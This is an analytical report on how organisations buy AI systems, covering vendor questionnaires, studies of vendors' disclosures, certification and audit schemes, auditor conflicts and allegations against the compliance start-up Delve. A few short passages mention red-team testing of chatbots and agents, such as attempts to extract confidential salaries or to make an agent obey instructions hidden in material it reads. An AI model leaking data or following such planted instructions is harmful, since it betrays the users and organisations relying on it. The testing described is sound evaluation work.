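- A file of certificates and questionnaire answers leaves the chance of failure at 2% but persuades the regulator to be lenient, which cuts the buyer's cost to $2 million. It saves $60,000 in expectation.
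- Extra testing cuts the chance of failure to 1.5% and leaves the cost at $5 million. It saves $25,000.

The file is the better purchase for the buyer, although only the testing makes anyone safer. Once the manager has the file, the value of the testing falls from $25,000 to $10,000, because a failure would then cost $2 million instead of $5 million. The manager in this example understands what the file does, so giving her more information about the system wouldn't change her mind.

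The example works only if the regulator gives credit for paperwork without checking it. American employment law offers some evidence that courts have done this. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination without clearly defining it, which left employers to decide what compliance meant, according to the summary of Lauren Edelman's 1992 research that Talking About Organizations gives in *Organizations and Law*. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* that these became symbols of compliance.

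*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined a representative sample of federal civil rights opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge treated the existence of such structures as evidence against discrimination without asking whether they were adequate. The pattern was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. These are correlations, and a judge who had already decided for the employer might have mentioned its policies to support the ruling. Still, an employer reading those opinions would have good reason to keep its policies on file. "Safe AI" is at least as vague as "discrimination", so vendors and buyers are similarly free to decide between themselves what counts as proof of safety.

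Meyer and Rowan expected appearances to matter most where outsiders can't easily judge the product. They observe that customers and governments can inspect a car but can't so easily discredit a high school graduate. They add that a large defence contractor may get paid for following agreed procedures even if its product is ineffective. A city can check whether its chatbot gives the right day for rubbish collection, but it has to judge catastrophic risk mostly by procedures and documents, because it can't count the catastrophes that a safeguard has prevented.

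### When visible work does some good

Visible work can make hidden work easier. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the case for rewarding basic skills is stronger if teaching them makes higher-level thinking easier to teach. The same may be true of some work at AI developers. Engineers hired to satisfy buyers' security reviews could also protect a dangerous model from theft. A developer could adapt the software it uses to measure accuracy for customers to test a model's knowledge of pathogens. Staff who get used to recording faults for an auditor may start recording near misses as well.

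The invented developer from earlier shows how much this could matter. Suppose it can hire freely, a stays at 10, and shared staff and tools halve the cost of an hour of hidden work. The developer then does four times as much hidden work. With b at 5, hidden work rises from 20% of total hours to 50%. With b at 1, it rises only from 1% to about 4%. A developer with no reason to do hidden work would still do none, so buyers' demands can increase the effect of a developer's existing concern about catastrophic risk but can't substitute for that concern.

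Offices created for show can also gain real influence. Meyer and Rowan note that a department gains power inside an organisation when it scores well on outsiders' measures, even if those measures are ceremonial. A compliance team that helps to win large contracts might therefore get a say in when a model is released, or it might use its influence to get a bigger compliance budget. But Krieger and colleagues cite several studies in which employers set up equal-opportunity offices and gave them no real authority to make changes.

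According to the same review of earlier research, agreements that held employers to goals and timetables for hiring and promotion increased the number of women and minority managers. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little, and may even have harmed some of the people they were meant to help. Anyone could check whether the goals were met by counting the managers, an advantage that would be hard to reproduce for catastrophic risk.

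## What do vendors answer in procurement questionnaires, and can buyers check it?

Many buyers start with a questionnaire because it is easy to send and the vendor does most of the work. Several industries have agreed on standard sets of questions so that vendors don't face a different list from every customer.

### Four standard questionnaires

Banks, healthcare companies and other large firms often use the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG), published by Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage supplier risk. According to Shared Assessments' *2026 SIG Workbook* (2025), thousands of organisations use it. The SIG covers a supplier's controls (the policies and technical measures that reduce risk) across roughly twenty subjects, including AI. State of AI, a website without named authors, counts 1,936 questions in the full version, 627 in the standard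 one and 128 in the short one.

The 2026 edition of the SIG questionnaire came out in September 2025 and refers to ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Shared Assessments says this helps buyers assess a supplier's practices from data collection to monitoring. Mitratech, a software firm that licenses the questionnaire, mentions new questions on AI governance in its guide *SIG 2026*, but no new subject area. AI already had its own subject area. Mitratech's *SIG 2024* lists it as new in the 2024 edition, while Rescana, another company in the field, dates it to 2025.

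The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote a questionnaire specifically for AI systems, whose current version is *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). Its questions follow the alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which has 247 control objectives in 18 areas of security, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). One control is to establish audit policies, and the matching question is whether the company reviews those policies every year. A company could truthfully answer yes even if its policies were useless. The AI-CAIQ also has a section where the company justifies its answers and supplies evidence, and a buyer will probably learn more from that section than from the answers.

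American universities use a questionnaire called the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit, or HECVAT. *HECVAT 4* (2025), an announcement by EDUCAUSE, a non-profit association for technology in higher education, introduced a version with a set of AI questions. HECVAT has 321 questions in seven sections, according to *What Is the HECVAT?*, a guide by the software company SaltyCloud. Vendors first answer a few questions that determine which of the others apply to them. One of the AI questions, as paraphrased in HECVAT Pro's *Large Language Model (LLM) Implementation Plans*, is whether the product uses a language model or will within a year. The University of Massachusetts says it requires a HECVAT from every supplier of AI products.

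A vendor needs to complete the HECVAT only once a year and can send the same copy to any institution. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has offered customers a set of pre-approved answers on request. Reusing answers saves much work, but a shared copy can't describe how a product will perform at a particular university. The model behind the product may also change during the year.

The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet is much shorter. The City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* reports that city staff had found vendors reluctant to answer questions about privacy and data use, and that other governments had the same complaint. About 50 agencies met in November 2023, and the coalition published the FactSheet in March 2024. By August 2025 it had more than 850 public agencies as members.

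### What the questions cover

The current form, GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, has 24 fields. They fall into these groups:

| Subject | Fields | What the vendor describes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and purpose | 5 | Vendor, system, overview, function, intended domain |
| Design and updates | 4 | Training data, type of model, inputs and outputs, update procedure |
| Testing and limits | 5 | Test data, performance, unusual inputs, best conditions, poor conditions |
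| Bias | 3 | Known biases, how the vendor manages them, any study of bias or accuracy |
| Problems in use | 2 | Monitoring, and how the agency can report errors |
| Understanding and access | 2 | Explanations of outputs, accessibility for people with disabilities |
| Law and policy | 3 | Local rules, data protection standards, responsible AI strategy |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 | – |

Nothing in the question prompts a vendor to mention catastrophic risk, but it could still do so under "responsible AI strategy", for example by linking to the frontier safety framework of the company that trained its model.

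None of the 18 questions in Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) is about catastrophic risk either. Vendors could raise it under two of them, which ask about foreseeable harms, including harm to society, and about how the vendor evaluates safety. Purdue prints a weak and a strong sample answer under every question, so vendors can see what it expects. The strong answer on harms is about a tool that invents policy details in draft emails and may summarise the words of non-native speakers badly. In the strong answer on safety, staff try to trick a chatbot into revealing confidential salaries.

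The other three questionnaires cover similar subjects, according to their publishers' summaries. EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* lists cybersecurity, privacy, accessibility and compliance. The Cloud Security Alliance lists governance, security, privacy and operational resilience for the AI-CAIQ. Shared Assessments mentions fairness, transparency and accountability. None of the summaries mentions weapons, large-scale attacks carried out with AI, or loss of control. The summaries are much shorter than the questionnaires, which may still include some questions about these risks. The AI-CAIQ is the most likely to, because the controls it is based on include regular assessments of an AI system's societal effects, according to the security company Tripwire.

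### What vendors wrote

The best evidence on the answers comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where Kuehnert and colleagues collected 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. These FactSheets used an earlier form, which had 23 prompts because it lacked the one on data protection. Two researchers independently scored the answers using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and then settled their disagreements. The rubric gives one point for little or no relevant information, two for partial information and three for specifics. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

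Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for. Of the 39, 16 got the top score for describing the intended use and its limits. Many clearly described the task, such as helping a city process building permits.

On training data, 22 of the 39 got the lowest score. One vendor had used "tens of thousands of images" and didn't say of what. Another had gathered its data "with proprietary methods". Ten vendors got two points, typically for naming the kind of data without saying where it came from. One of them, for example, had trained a permit-review tool on old project files supplied by cities, but didn't name the cities. A buyer in a small desert town would need to know whether the files came from similar places to judge whether the tool would work there. The other seven vendors gave specific answers.

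Vendors' answers about performance were worse. The form has an explicit question about the system's current level of performance, yet 21 of the 39 vendors gave no results. Of those 21, 18 mentioned a metric but gave no number for it. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 22 as the number of vendors with the lowest score on evaluation.) A score of three points required both results and an account of how the vendor got them, and no vendor's answer on performance metrics earned it.

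The vendors who gave numbers tended to describe their test cases only as "internal" or "proprietary". None used a public test set, so a city couldn't compare two products even when both vendors reported accuracy. Some vendors answered the question with business results instead, such as a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time. Those figures are useful to know, but they don't measure the quality of the reports.

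The GovAI Coalition's earlier form, *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, gave vendors a model of a better answer. It includes a completed example, adapted from one by IBM, for a program that classifies sounds. The example names a public dataset, explains how the developer divided it between training and testing, and gives three performance figures. It also discloses that nobody has evaluated the possible bias from having so much speech and music in the data.

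Even these figures would puzzle most buyers. The program scores 0.357 on one metric and 0.968 on another, both out of a maximum of 1. The higher score means that, given one clip with a particular sound and one without it, the program ranks the right clip higher about 97% of the time. The lower score reflects how many false alarms come with the correct detections, and false alarms add up quickly when a sound is rare. A vendor could make the program look excellent or poor by reporting only one of these scores.

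These 39 vendors may well be more open than most. They all chose to fill in a voluntary form, and the team recruited its interviewees from people involved with the coalition. The scoring also required judgement, since the rubric wasn't designed for a form with 23 separate answers. But harsh scoring is unlikely to account for all 21 forms found to have no performance results.

### Why vendors disclose so little

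Many vendors treat the FactSheet as an advertisement. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed forms for customers to browse, and one vendor said the aim was to "maximize the eyeballs". Vendors must submit a form to join the coalition, which reviews it mainly for completeness. A vendor therefore gets most of the benefit from completing the form, whether or not the answers are informative.

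Some buyers don't want technical answers. A finance specialist in one city told the researchers that he or she cared only about how the product solved the problem, not about the programming. A vendor writing for buyers like this will describe the product's benefits.

Vendors also worry about competitors. In the United States, members of the public can request many government documents under freedom of information laws, so vendors assume that anything they write to a city may reach a rival. One vendor said that its methods were its "edge" and that it wouldn't put them on the form. Small firms without legal departments worried most. Comparing the public FactSheets with the restricted ones could help test how much fear of publicity affects vendors' answers.

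A vendor might reasonably hide the instructions it gives its model, because a competitor could copy them. An accuracy score seems to give a competitor less to copy. The 18 vendors who named a metric but gave no number may have been protecting a secret, but it seems at least as likely that they hadn't run the test or didn't like the result.

Finally, vendors can't answer some questions because the model's developer never gave them the information. Several vendors wanted the coalition to add standard entries for the common models so that they could tick one. This would tell a city which developer's documents to look up, but it wouldn't make the developer publish more than it does now.

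### The FactSheet as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that buyers expect the wrong thing from FactSheets. They say a FactSheet can't support a technical evaluation, but it gives buyers and vendors a shared vocabulary and shows buyers where to ask more. One vendor wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case". That answer is nearly worthless on its own, but the city can follow up by describing its own use and asking how the product would do there. When a vendor writes that human reviewers deal with bias, the city can ask who the reviewers are and what they check.

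The interviews offer some support for this. A privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the agency not to use the form as a "gotcha". Another vendor found that sharing more with state and local governments brought it better opportunities. If that is common, vendors benefit from being open, and their incentive to write advertising copy is weaker than it seems.

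The defence is plausible but rests on what participants said about their own relationships. Nobody has measured whether vendors who start with vague answers give better ones when a city follows up. The researchers advise the coalition not to base any seal of approval on the FactSheet alone, and they advise cities to supplement it with independent audits, trials and the experience of other governments that have bought the same product.

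The defence also assumes that somebody at the city reads the form, spots the gap and can press the vendor about it. The other Carnegie Mellon study gives reasons to doubt all three.

### Purchases that nobody reviews

Johnson and colleagues interviewed city employees between December 2023 and June 2024. Small purchases skip the tender because they fall below price limits. One procurement director said these limits were meant to sort purchases by risk, using cost as the measure. That makes sense for vehicles and building work, where mistakes tend to be more expensive on larger contracts.

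Price is a much worse guide to the risk of AI. One city ran a generative AI trial that cost $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that recorded people without proper consent, and the city's IT leader worried that the vendor could train its models on residents' information. Neither purchase would have gone to anyone who sends vendors a questionnaire. The IT leader said that his department often learned of such purchases only afterward.

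A similar gap arises when a city adopts another government's contract with a vendor. The city often doesn't reopen the terms, so it also goes without anything the first government didn't ask for.

Some cities have partly closed the gap. One centrally reviews every product from an outside company, including donations. Another added its AI review to an online purchasing system that staff already had to use, and an analyst there was fairly confident that it would catch new AI systems. Both cities already had a central process to build on, which most of the others lacked.

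### Not knowing what to ask, or what to do with the answer

Employees in cities without AI standards often didn't know what to ask vendors. One procurement specialist said that protecting the city from the risks of AI was part of her job, but that she didn't really know what the risks were. Vendors tended not to volunteer basic information. One city bought a chatbot without discussing inaccurate answers with the vendor, although inaccuracy is the risk companies name most often in McKinsey's survey.

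With a standard questionnaire, buyers know to ask for performance figures, but they may still not know how to judge them. Jennifer (a pseudonym), a privacy specialist in the study, worked in a department that asked for these figures. She had no way to tell whether they were good. Although employees wanted clear thresholds, the groups that write template questions have deliberately left those to each city because cities differ in how much risk they will accept. That is fair, but it leaves the hardest part of the job to the people who asked for help. Many agencies instead look for a security certificate or audit report, which at least has a defined standard for passing.

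Some cities did their own checking. Hana, an IT analyst, wanted to know whether a gunshot detection system was still working well. The vendor supplied neither an evaluation nor advice on how to do one, so her department invented its own metrics. Hugo, a chief information officer, preferred that the city do the evaluation, because a vendor that evaluates its own system can choose what to report. But many interviewees thought that monitoring performance was the vendor's job.

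### Little leverage over vendors

When cities did ask, vendors often refused to say whether their training data contained copyrighted material, whether they would train on the city's own data, or how accurate the system was for different groups of people. Several cited intellectual property. Some vendors were more open. One explained the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of conditions where they performed badly.

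A vendor's refusal to answer is useful if the buyer will act on it. Rebecca, who led her city's data work, asked a vendor for basic facts about its model's performance, and the vendor said they were proprietary. City policy made that answer unacceptable and required an AI review before purchase, so she turned the product down. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor hadn't met the city's standards. Vendors that learn they can make sales anyway have little reason to answer the next questionnaire properly.

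So some of a buyer's apparent weakness towards vendors comes from inside its organisation. A city can fix that part without more bargaining power by giving its reviewers the right to say no.

Some vendors that added AI features to software already under contract wouldn't let cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but payroll software is much harder to replace than a video-call service. Johnson and colleagues conclude that refusals like these undermine the hope that government purchasing will make the AI market regulate itself. Their evidence comes from the early days of the GovAI Coalition, which was set up partly to give cities more bargaining power as a group. But most of the FactSheets that Kuehnert and colleagues scored more than a year later still had no performance results.

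### Do large companies do better?

A large company should have an easier time than a small city because it has more staff to read answers and a vendor has more to lose by annoying it. No study of corporate questionnaires compares with the one on FactSheets. SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* notes that the shared index of HECVATs closed in July 2025 and that vendors and universities now exchange them directly, so outsiders can't easily collect them.

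The most relevant figures are second-hand. State of AI's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence* cites a September 2025 survey of 136 organisations by Ethisphere, a business ethics company, and two partners. It reports that 85% of ethics and compliance teams lacked adequate AI safeguards for dealing with vendors, although 84% were directly responsible for risks from outside companies. Only 15% had put AI clauses in their code of conduct for vendors, and 14% had audited at least half of their vendors. The 85% may simply be the teams without AI clauses, since the two figures add up to 100%, which would make it less alarming than it sounds. The figures also aren't broken down by company size, but they give no sign that companies have solved the problem.

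Companies do have longer questionnaires, and more of them. The risk-management firm ProcessUnity scheduled a new AI section with eight controls for March 2026. One of its questions is whether the vendor has a process to log every version of its model. As with the AI-CAIQ's question about audit policies, a yes shows that a process exists on paper, not how well the model works.

Asking for evidence is a better sign of a serious buyer than asking more questions, and smaller organisations can do it as well as large corporations. The American Civil Liberties Union, a non-profit, asks vendors to answer yes, no or not applicable in its *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025), and requires them to state the evidence for each answer or point to the document that contains it.

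Prestige may matter as much as size. EDUCAUSE's *AI Procurement in Higher Education*, which draws on interviews with 12 university IT and procurement leaders, opens with a scenario about an apparently fictional administrator called Lila. She easily negotiated special deals at her old, prestigious university because vendors liked to advertise the connection, but she can't at her new one. The scenario is about price, but a vendor might also consider prestige when deciding how much staff time to spend on a buyer's questions. Lewis Silkin's warning that the big model providers rarely negotiate applies to large buyers too.

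### Checking one claim about accuracy

One vendor in the FactSheet study wrote that its chatbot for office staff "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests" and that customer feedback supported this. Suppose a city is considering buying this chatbot to answer employees' questions about leave, pay and expenses.

The city should follow up by asking how many questions the vendor used to test the version now on sale, who wrote them, and who decided which answers were right. It should also ask how many questions the chatbot answered correctly, how many it got wrong, and how many it declined to answer.

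To interpret an accuracy figure, buyers need to know how many questions the chatbot declined to answer. If a vendor reports 90% accuracy on a test of 1,000 questions, most people would assume the chatbot answered all of them and got 900 right. But the vendor can also report 90% if the chatbot declined 400 questions and got 540 of the other 600 right. Employees would then get a correct answer only 54% of the time.

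A specific answer may still not show how well a product works. In Purdue's example of a strong answer about performance, staff rated the accuracy of 50 AI-written meeting summaries at 4.5 out of 5, and drafting time fell from 30 minutes to five. A buyer would still need to ask whether the raters compared the summaries with recordings of the meetings. If they worked from memory, a well-written summary that left out a decision could easily get full marks.

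The evidence that would come closest to settling the matter is a test on the city's own questions:

1. The personnel department takes 200 real questions from its helpdesk records, removes names, and writes down the correct answers. It doesn't show them to the vendor beforehand, so the vendor can't tune the product to them.
2. The city decides what it will accept before it sees any results, for example at least 90% correct and no serious mistakes about pay. It should also find out how often its own helpdesk gets such questions right, since a chatbot at 88% might be an improvement.
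3. The vendor runs the questions on the version that the city would buy. If the city can't get access before signing, the vendor can do this at the demonstration, with city staff watching.
4. Two personnel officers mark the answers separately and compare notes where they disagree.

Suppose the chatbot gets 150 of 200 questions right, or 75%. Chance could plausibly shift that score by about six points either way, so the product has clearly missed the 90% mark and the city can stop testing. If it gets 184 right, or 92%, the margin is about four points, and the true figure could be anywhere from 88% to 96%. The city would need roughly 1,000 questions to be reasonably sure that a product scoring 92% was above 90%. A test that a small city can afford is therefore much better at catching bad products than at confirming good ones.

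Tests for rare failures need even more care. In Purdue's strong sample answer on safety, the chatbot revealed salary data in two of ten attempts to extract it, and staff then changed its instructions. The answer doesn't mention any retesting. Even if the chatbot had then resisted ten attempts in a row, its failure rate could still have been about one in four.

The result also applies only to the version tested. A sensible precaution, described in another of Purdue's strong answers, is to stay on the current version until the new one has passed the same test. Buyers can do this only if the vendor allows it. In the GovAI Coalition's completed example, a customer who doesn't want the annual update has to stop using the product.

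## What do certificates and audit reports prove?

A buyer that can't test a product can ask whether an outsider has examined it. The outsider may have looked at the company's procedures, the security of its product or the behaviour of its AI model, and a pass on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a company can keep good records and protect its customers' data but still sell a chatbot that gives made-up answers.

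| Scheme | What the examiner looks at | Who examines and who pays | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A service's controls, mainly for data security | An accounting firm; the vendor pays | A detailed report with the accountant's opinion |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages information security | A certification body; the vendor pays | A certificate, normally valid for three years |
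| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | A certification body; the vendor pays | A certificate, normally valid for three years |
| FedRAMP | The security of a cloud service sold to US federal agencies | An approved assessor, usually paid by the vendor, then government officials | Official authorisation of the service |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's behaviour and the controls around it | The standard's publisher and an outside auditor; the vendor pays | A certificate, with new tests every quarter |

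### How a SOC 2 report comes about

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules for SOC 2. The vendor decides which service the report will cover. The report must cover security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". Processing integrity, the optional subject closest to a chatbot's accuracy, concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately.

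The vendor then describes the service, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous attack on a compliance company, says the auditor should write the rest, including the tests, their results and the overall opinion. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. For example, if a vendor says it closes the accounts of departing staff within a day, the auditor might pick 20 people who left and check when their accounts closed.

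A Type II report is therefore decent evidence that particular controls worked during a particular period. But a report on January to June doesn't cover an AI feature the vendor launched in September. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises buyers to check whether the services they depend on are in scope, what has changed since the tests, and how independent the auditor was. Buyers should also read the test results, because an auditor can find some failures and still give a favourable opinion.

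### The ISO standards, the NIST framework and FedRAMP

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks to its information and chooses controls. It must explain why it omits any control the standard lists. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results. Auditors from a certification body first read the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what it wrote down. They return for a shorter check each year and a full one every third year.

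ISO/IEC 42001, which dates from December 2023, applies much the same cycle to AI. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps* (2026) calls it the first management standard of its kind for AI. A certified company needs an AI policy, people responsible for it, and procedures for assessing risks and how its systems affect individuals and society.

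The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance that groups risk management into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. It is often mentioned alongside the ISO standard, but NIST doesn't certify anyone against it, so a vendor that claims to be "NIST AI certified" is relying on a private firm's scheme.

FedRAMP is a US government programme for the security of cloud services. Under the traditional process, a vendor documents its controls, which come from a NIST catalogue and are stricter when a breach could do more damage. An approved assessor tests the controls, and a federal agency reads the evidence and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The vendor must then keep reporting weaknesses. In 2025 the programme began testing a faster route, called 20x, that relies more on automated evidence.

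The agency's role is an advantage over SOC 2 and the ISO certificates, because someone who doesn't work for the vendor or its auditor reads the evidence and can reject the service. But the agency is still judging whether the service protects government data, not how a model behaves.

### What could a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 still sell?

A hypothetical vendor sells a chatbot to personnel departments. In its list of the chatbot's risks, it notes that wrong answers about pay could harm employees. Its own tests show that 12% of answers are wrong. Managers decide that an on-screen warning is enough, write down their reasons and set a date to review the decision. An auditor samples these records, interviews the manager who signed them and finds that the company followed its procedure. The vendor gets its certificate without reducing the error rate, because the standard sets no minimum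 accuracy.

A model developer could do the same with a more dangerous product. Because the standard requires companies to consider effects on society, an auditor should notice if an assessment never mentions misuse. But the developer chooses how to measure the risk and how much of it to accept. It could run a cursory test of whether the model helps people make pathogens, rate the risk as low and release the model. The auditor has a whole management system to review and probably won't repeat the test, or have the expertise to.

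The procedure still has some value because, in the example, it required somebody to measure the 12% and a named manager to accept it. A vendor without any procedure might never have learned the figure. Buyers can use this by asking for the assessment of the product they are buying instead of relying on the certificate alone.

What a certificate proves also depends on its scope. AWS announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 for services that included Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. It covers how AWS manages Bedrock, not how the other companies trained their models. Anthropic, which does train models, announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. OpenAI has offered business customers SOC 2 Type II reports. Buyers should ask for the current certificate or report, since the list of covered products can change.

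### Testing the agent itself

AIUC-1 is closer to what a buyer of an AI agent wants to know. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. Zeltser, who writes about security, counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

According to Schellman, the first audit firm approved for the scheme, AIUC first helps the company fix gaps in its policies and technology. AIUC then tries to make the agent invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools, produce harmful text or obey instructions hidden in material it reads. Finally, the outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Sensiba, another audit firm, says that the auditor also reviews the live product's code, settings and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts.

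AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. That partly deals with the problem of models that change after a test.

An agent can pass a test and still fail in use. Suppose it gets through 3,000 hostile prompts without failing. Its true failure rate on prompts like those could be as high as about one in 1,000, so if attackers sent it 100,000 a year, it could fail about 100 times. Real attackers will also keep using whatever works. A pass also depends partly on how good the testers are at attacking. Stanford HAI reports that on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, several leading models got good ratings in normal use, but all the tested models did worse when users tried to get round their safeguards.

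The result also applies only to one agent, with its own instructions and tools. If a booking agent refuses to discuss pathogens, a buyer learns little about what the same underlying model would do in another product.

### How widely do companies use these standards?

In Stanford HAI and McKinsey's survey of about 500 organisations, 36% said ISO/IEC 42001 influenced their decisions about responsible AI, 33% named the NIST framework, and 43% named the EU's AI Act. The survey had not offered ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework as answers before, so it can't show whether their influence has changed.

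A company that borrowed a few headings from ISO/IEC 42001 for its AI policy could honestly have ticked the box for being influenced by the standard, but certification requires much more. The share of companies with certificates could therefore be far lower than the share that ticked the box.

Figures for AIUC-1 are even easier to misread because they count members of the consortium that helped to develop or support the standard, not certified agents. Schellman mentions more than 60 security leaders in the consortium, Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* more than 100 and Sensiba more than 250. The consortium may have grown between the dates of these sources.

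### Do certificates pick out the better firms?

Signalling theory predicts that a certificate distinguishes careful firms from careless ones only if the careless ones find it too expensive to get. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Benjamin Edelman tested this on the privacy seals that websites displayed in the 2000s. He took more than 500,000 leading sites from an internet provider's list and noted which had a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer. He then looked the sites up in SiteAdvisor, a service whose robots checked for spam and malicious software.

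SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of sites with the TRUSTe seal untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman found that the difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites, which might be more likely both to want a seal and to cause trouble. BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, had some positive value, though limited.

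TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion. It said 12% of applicants failed to get certified and every certified site had to change something first. Virus Bulletin's *Web trust symbol can't be trusted* (2006) reports that TRUSTe also claimed many of the worst offenders had since left its list. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe's figures and Edelman's can both be right. If dubious sites were keener than others to get a seal, they could have improved a little and still been worse than the average site without one. TRUSTe and Edelman also measured different things. TRUSTe certified how sites handled personal data, and critics quoted in Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* complained that a site needed only to have a privacy policy, not a good one. A visitor who took the seal as a promise of no spam was assuming more than TRUSTe had certified.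 Buyers would make the same mistake if they took ISO/IEC 42001 certification to mean that a model is safe.

Research on ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, is more encouraging. As with ISO/IEC 42001, outside auditors examine procedures, and the standard sets no limit on results, in this case pollution. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American industrial facilities and found that certified ones complied better with air pollution law. It tried to adjust for the possibility that cleaner firms were more likely to get certified, but such an adjustment is less convincing than an experiment.

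So a procedural standard can be associated with better conduct. In this case, though, the law already limited emissions, and inspectors could measure them. Catastrophic risk can't be measured this way, so it would be unwise to expect the same effect there.

### When the audited firm pays

Under all the schemes in the table, the company that wants to pass usually pays for the examination. Edelman (2006) pointed out that strict rules are unlikely when a certifier earns a fee for every certificate it issues and nothing for turning an applicant down. An auditor can also lose a client to a more lenient competitor. But professional rules, accreditation and the fear of scandal discourage leniency.

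An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the change in payment may not be the only cause of these results.

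SOC 2 tries to prevent whoever builds a company's controls from also vouching for them. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) claims that a growing number of audit firms own shares in the software platforms that build their clients' controls. The press release names no firms, and RISCPoint sells compliance services, so the claim is a reason to ask an auditor about its investments but poor evidence of how many auditors have a conflict.

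AIUC-1 only partly separates the roles. Schellman describes itself as purely an independent assessor, but AIUC publishes the standard, helps clients meet it and runs the tests whose results the auditor reviews. A founder of Anthropic was also an early investor in AIUC, and certified agents might run on Anthropic's models, though this conflict of interest is fairly remote.

AIUC's defence is that it ties the tests to insurance through Lloyd's of London. The summary of Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with the company's co-founder, says this gives the tester "skin in the game". The argument holds to the extent that AIUC itself loses money when a certified agent fails. If other insurers bear most of the loss, AIUC mainly risks its reputation with them, which could still matter a lot to a young company that needs their backing.

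### The allegations against Delve

The most serious recent dispute concerns Delve, an American start-up that sells software to help companies get through SOC 2 and similar audits. It has advertised AI companies such as Lovable and Bland as clients. In late December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of customers that Delve had exposed their audit reports through a public spreadsheet, and that the reports were fraudulent. DeepDelver, who worked for one of these customers, later published a long analysis, which Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* dates to 18 March 2026.

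DeepDelver and other customers examined 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its own company. All 259 Type II reports stated that the client had no security incidents, no significant changes among key staff and no departing customers during the period. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the conclusions, supplied false evidence such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and had the reports signed by audit firms that barely checked them.

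Delve denied this in *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said it had never issued audit reports, that independent licensed auditors tested the controls and wrote the final opinions, and that the minutes were only templates for customers to edit. It considered similar wording normal because many clients adopt the same standard controls. Its chief executive, Kaushik, later blamed a cyberattack and a smear campaign in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, and said the posts mixed fabricated claims with material taken out of context. He also admitted that Delve had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards. Delve said it was removing some audit firms from its network, stopping automation that touched audits and offering customers free re-audits. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported in April that the start-up accelerator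 Y Combinator had dropped Delve from its directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways".

Shared templates would explain identical lists of controls, but not identical facts about 259 companies. If each company had a 5% chance of a significant change among key staff during the period, the chance that none had such a change would be less than one in 500,000. Delve's best answer is that the leaked files were drafts, which auditors still had to test and correct. The central question is whether they did, and DeepDelver's evidence on that is less direct. The allegations also come from an anonymous former customer with a grievance.

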